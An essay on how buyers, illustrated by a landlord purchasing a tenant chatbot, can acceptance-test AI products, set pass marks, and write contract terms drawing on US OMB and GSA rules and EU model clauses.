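An acceptance test is one that a product has to pass before the buyer accepts and pays for it. US federal agencies have a similar requirement under *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets their purchasing policy. They have to test AI products before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable". For later independent evaluations, they have to use their own data, which should resemble real use as closely as possible and be inaccessible to the vendor.

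The landlord can do much the same. Its staff collect 300 emergency messages from past years, about gas, flooding, broken heating and threats of self-harm, and 300 ordinary messages picked at random. They remove names and addresses. Before anyone sees the assistant's answers, they write down what the response to each message must and must not contain. They send the messages through the web page that tenants will use, with the landlord's documents, instructions and filters in place. A time-out on an emergency message counts as a failure, because the tenant gets no help.

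The vendor hosts the assistant, so its servers receive every test message, and each message is secret only until the landlord first uses it. The landlord can save half of its test messages for later tests, never share the expected answers, and include a contract term that forbids the vendor from tuning the product on the messages.

The landlord also has to choose a pass mark, which could pass an assistant that is not good enough or fail one that is. Suppose the landlord wants 95% confidence that the assistant mishandles fewer than 1% of emergencies. It could require no failures in 300 emergency messages, or allow up to five in 1,050.

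| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300 messages, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 1,050 messages, up to 5 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

Both tests reject a product with a 1% failure rate 95% of the time, but the shorter one also rejects a quarter of products that fail only once in 1,000 emergencies. At two minutes per response, the shorter test takes 10 hours of reading and the longer one takes 35. When a missed gas leak could kill someone, rejecting a good product is the less serious mistake, so the shorter test is defensible if the landlord can't manage the longer one. But the landlord can't keep repeating the shorter test on new messages until the product passes.

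The buyer should also choose the fairness pass mark before it sees the results. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria, defines adverse impact in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* as a selection rate below a threshold that an organisation's ethics committee sets, and gives 70%, 80% and 90% as examples. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 would pass at 80% and fail at 90%.

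OMB wants agencies to be able to evaluate a system regularly after launch, for example every three or six months. The landlord could also read 200 random conversations a month. If 2% of conversations go wrong, it has a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if only 1% of conversations are emergencies, the sample will contain only about two of them. Staff should also search the logs for words such as "gas" and "smoke" and read every conversation they find. The random sample helps reveal emergencies that tenants described in other words.

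### Procurement rules in the US and the EU

A second federal memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), covers large language models. It requires agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a card), guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that needs more can ask for the standing instructions the model receives, the types of output its filters restrict, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any controls a reseller has added. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

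These questions are useful and overlap with several in the table, but the memorandum uses "bias" mainly in a political sense. It implements an executive order requiring models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and its example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency could collect every listed document without learning whether a chatbot serves Spanish speakers as well as it serves English speakers, although OMB mentions that some purchases will need comparisons across languages.

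Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both complaints, because it does not require an outside tester for anything on the minimum list, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The Department of Energy (2026) has since written the memorandum into its mandatory purchasing policy. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

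The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, has gone further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). I think she is right to object, because a buyer that tests for an undefined property makes the same mistake as a vendor that advertises one.

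In the EU, public buyers can use optional, ready-made contract terms. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary on how to adapt them. The Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is by its own description a working document that does not reflect an official position, and it leaves full responsibility with whoever uses it. Private companies can use the clauses too, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

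While the EU AI Act was still a draft, Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that providers could manipulate which version of the clauses applied if they were allowed to judge for themselves whether a use was high-risk. A buyer can avoid this by making that choice itself, based on the harm a failure could do. Our landlord's assistant would probably qualify for the light version, but the landlord might still want stricter terms for emergencies.

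Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to give buyers instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a buyer that wants this information should make it a condition of the contract. Buyers of an ordinary customer-service assistant will need to do so even after those dates, because the Act doesn't usually class such products as high-risk.

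### Contract terms

Few public contracts contain such conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports that across thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. These percentages don't measure how strong the provisions are, since a good audit clause counts the same as a bad one. Some of these contracts run for a decade or more, so an omission can last just as long.

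**Configuration record.** The contract should include the dated configuration record as an annex and the vendor's promise that the live service will match it. Otherwise, the vendor can change the product without breaching the contract.

**Notice of changes.** GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse. But a vendor that changes a filter without retesting won't know whether bias increased, so it may never report the change. The landlord's contract should instead require notice of any new model version and any change to the instructions, filters, thresholds, data sources or suppliers. Two weeks' warning seems reasonable, except for urgent security fixes, which the vendor could report the next day.

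**Retesting.** To act on notice of a new version, the landlord needs access to it before tenants get it, and the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails the acceptance test. OMB encourages agencies to ask for this kind of rollback. A vendor can't keep every old version running forever, so the contract might guarantee access to the old one for 60 days, long enough for the vendor to fix the problem or for the landlord to switch off the assistant in an orderly way.

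**Audit rights.** The audit clause should list which records and test accounts the auditor gets, how much notice the vendor needs and who pays, because "the buyer may audit the system" is too vague to enforce. One fair split is for the buyer to pay for an annual audit unless the product misses an agreed pass mark, in which case the vendor pays. The clause should also permit harmful test requests, which a vendor's online terms may forbid. GSA's clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Private buyers should copy that rule, because an employee who clicks "accept" on updated terms could otherwise give away the right to test.

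**Permission to publish.** OMB forbids contracts that stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's test methods and results internally, but this doesn't let the agency warn other buyers. The landlord should ask for permission to publish its own results and share them with other landlords once the vendor has had two weeks to point out factual errors.

**Remedies.** The FTC's order did not get Workado's customers a refund, so a buyer that wants one needs to have it in the contract. Small credits give a vendor little reason to fix a model. If the landlord pays $60,000 a year, a 5% credit for a bad month is $250, far less than the repair would cost. A better sequence is a deadline for repair, then suspension without payment, then termination with a refund of the unused part of the fee. OMB tells agencies to label the important requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it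 easier to end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a problem.

Vendors will want a limit on what they might owe, and GSA accepted one. Its clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. A similar cap on the landlord's $60,000 contract would be $15,000. If removing the assistant and restoring the old service cost $40,000, the landlord would pay the remaining $25,000 even though the vendor was at fault. It may still be worth accepting such a cap to get stronger terms on notice and testing.

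### When the vendor resells another company's model

Suppose the landlord's vendor rents its language model from a large AI company, and the landlord has the right to inspect "all safety records for the model." The vendor complies by giving the landlord's auditor everything it has: its own 2,400 prompts and the AI company's public model card. The auditor learns almost nothing about the model from these, because the AI company holds the internal test results. It never signed the landlord's contract and doesn't give its customers' customers access.

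OMB tells agencies that what they can learn through a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. GSA's clause tries to pass obligations down the supply chain, but only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit in its comments, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". If a vendor sends each message to the AI company's servers, the obligations should reach that company. If the vendor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the model's developer never handles the data and has no obligations to the government. That seems fair to developers who give models away, but the vendor then has to do the testing the developer won't do for it.

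Hiring software often combines parts from several companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that none of these companies can see enough to audit the whole system, even if they all cooperate. Bias can also come from the way the parts interact. For example, one company's software might misread some foreign date formats on CVs and leave out a few years of work. A second company's software ranks applicants fairly by the experience it is given, and the employer rejects anyone with less than three years. The first company can show high overall accuracy and the second can show equal treatment, but qualified applicants from abroad still get rejected.

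I think the argument is right about causes but too pessimistic about outcomes. The employer could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in date format and compare the decisions, without knowing how any part of the system works. This would show that the system disadvantages some applicants. Finding the part to repair would require cooperation, which Sharma and Molamohammadi doubt is enough.

The landlord's contract should therefore make the vendor responsible for the whole assistant, whichever company's part fails. The vendor should also name the model and version it rents, list the rights it couldn't obtain from the AI company, and pass on that company's notices of changes quickly. If the AI company takes seven days to report a change and the vendor takes another seven, an assistant that handles 500 conversations a day will have handled 7,000 before the landlord hears about the change.

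### When a small buyer gets no answer

A large AI company has little reason to negotiate with a landlord who pays a few hundred dollars a month. If the company refuses to explain a claim, the buyer should treat that claim as unsupported, though the refusal doesn't show that the product is bad.

The simplest response is to compare vendors by what they are willing to show. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) recommended that the US government prefer suppliers that provide enough documentation, access and freedom to evaluate. A small buyer has less influence on the market than the government, but it can still choose a slightly less impressive product whose vendor answers questions.

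If no vendor does, the buyer can often test a trial account, provided the terms allow it. A buyer without the staff to run a test could watch the vendor run it. OMB lets agencies do this if they monitor the test closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

Small buyers can also pool their tests. If ten landlords each contribute 105 emergency messages, they have the 1,050 needed for the larger acceptance test, and each spends only three and a half hours reading responses. The result holds only for the configuration they share, so each landlord should still check a few dozen questions whose answers depend on its own documents, such as what its emergency number is. The group would also be a bigger customer and might get terms that no landlord could get alone.

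However, the Federation of American Scientists warns that when many governments pool their purchasing under one jointly negotiated contract, they can all end up with the same bad terms. Sharing experience is less risky, but even large buyers neglect it. In April 2026, a review of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, cited by TAIRC, found that the agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from them. A shared folder of useful clauses and failed tests would cost ten landlords very little.

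The buyer can also narrow what the product does. The landlord could limit the assistant to questions about office hours and the status of repairs, or have it draft responses that staff check before sending. TAIRC warns against counting human review as a safeguard unless reviewers have the information, skill, time and authority to intervene, so an employee who has to approve 500 drafts a day doesn't count as a safeguard. A short pilot is another option, but it should have an end date and a pass mark, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding to buy it.

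For some uses, no workaround is good enough. The landlord shouldn't buy a system to decide whom to evict if the vendor won't explain its error rates. It can probably use the system to answer questions about rent and repairs, with the gas emergency number printed at the top of the page, outside the chat window, where a change to the model can't affect it.
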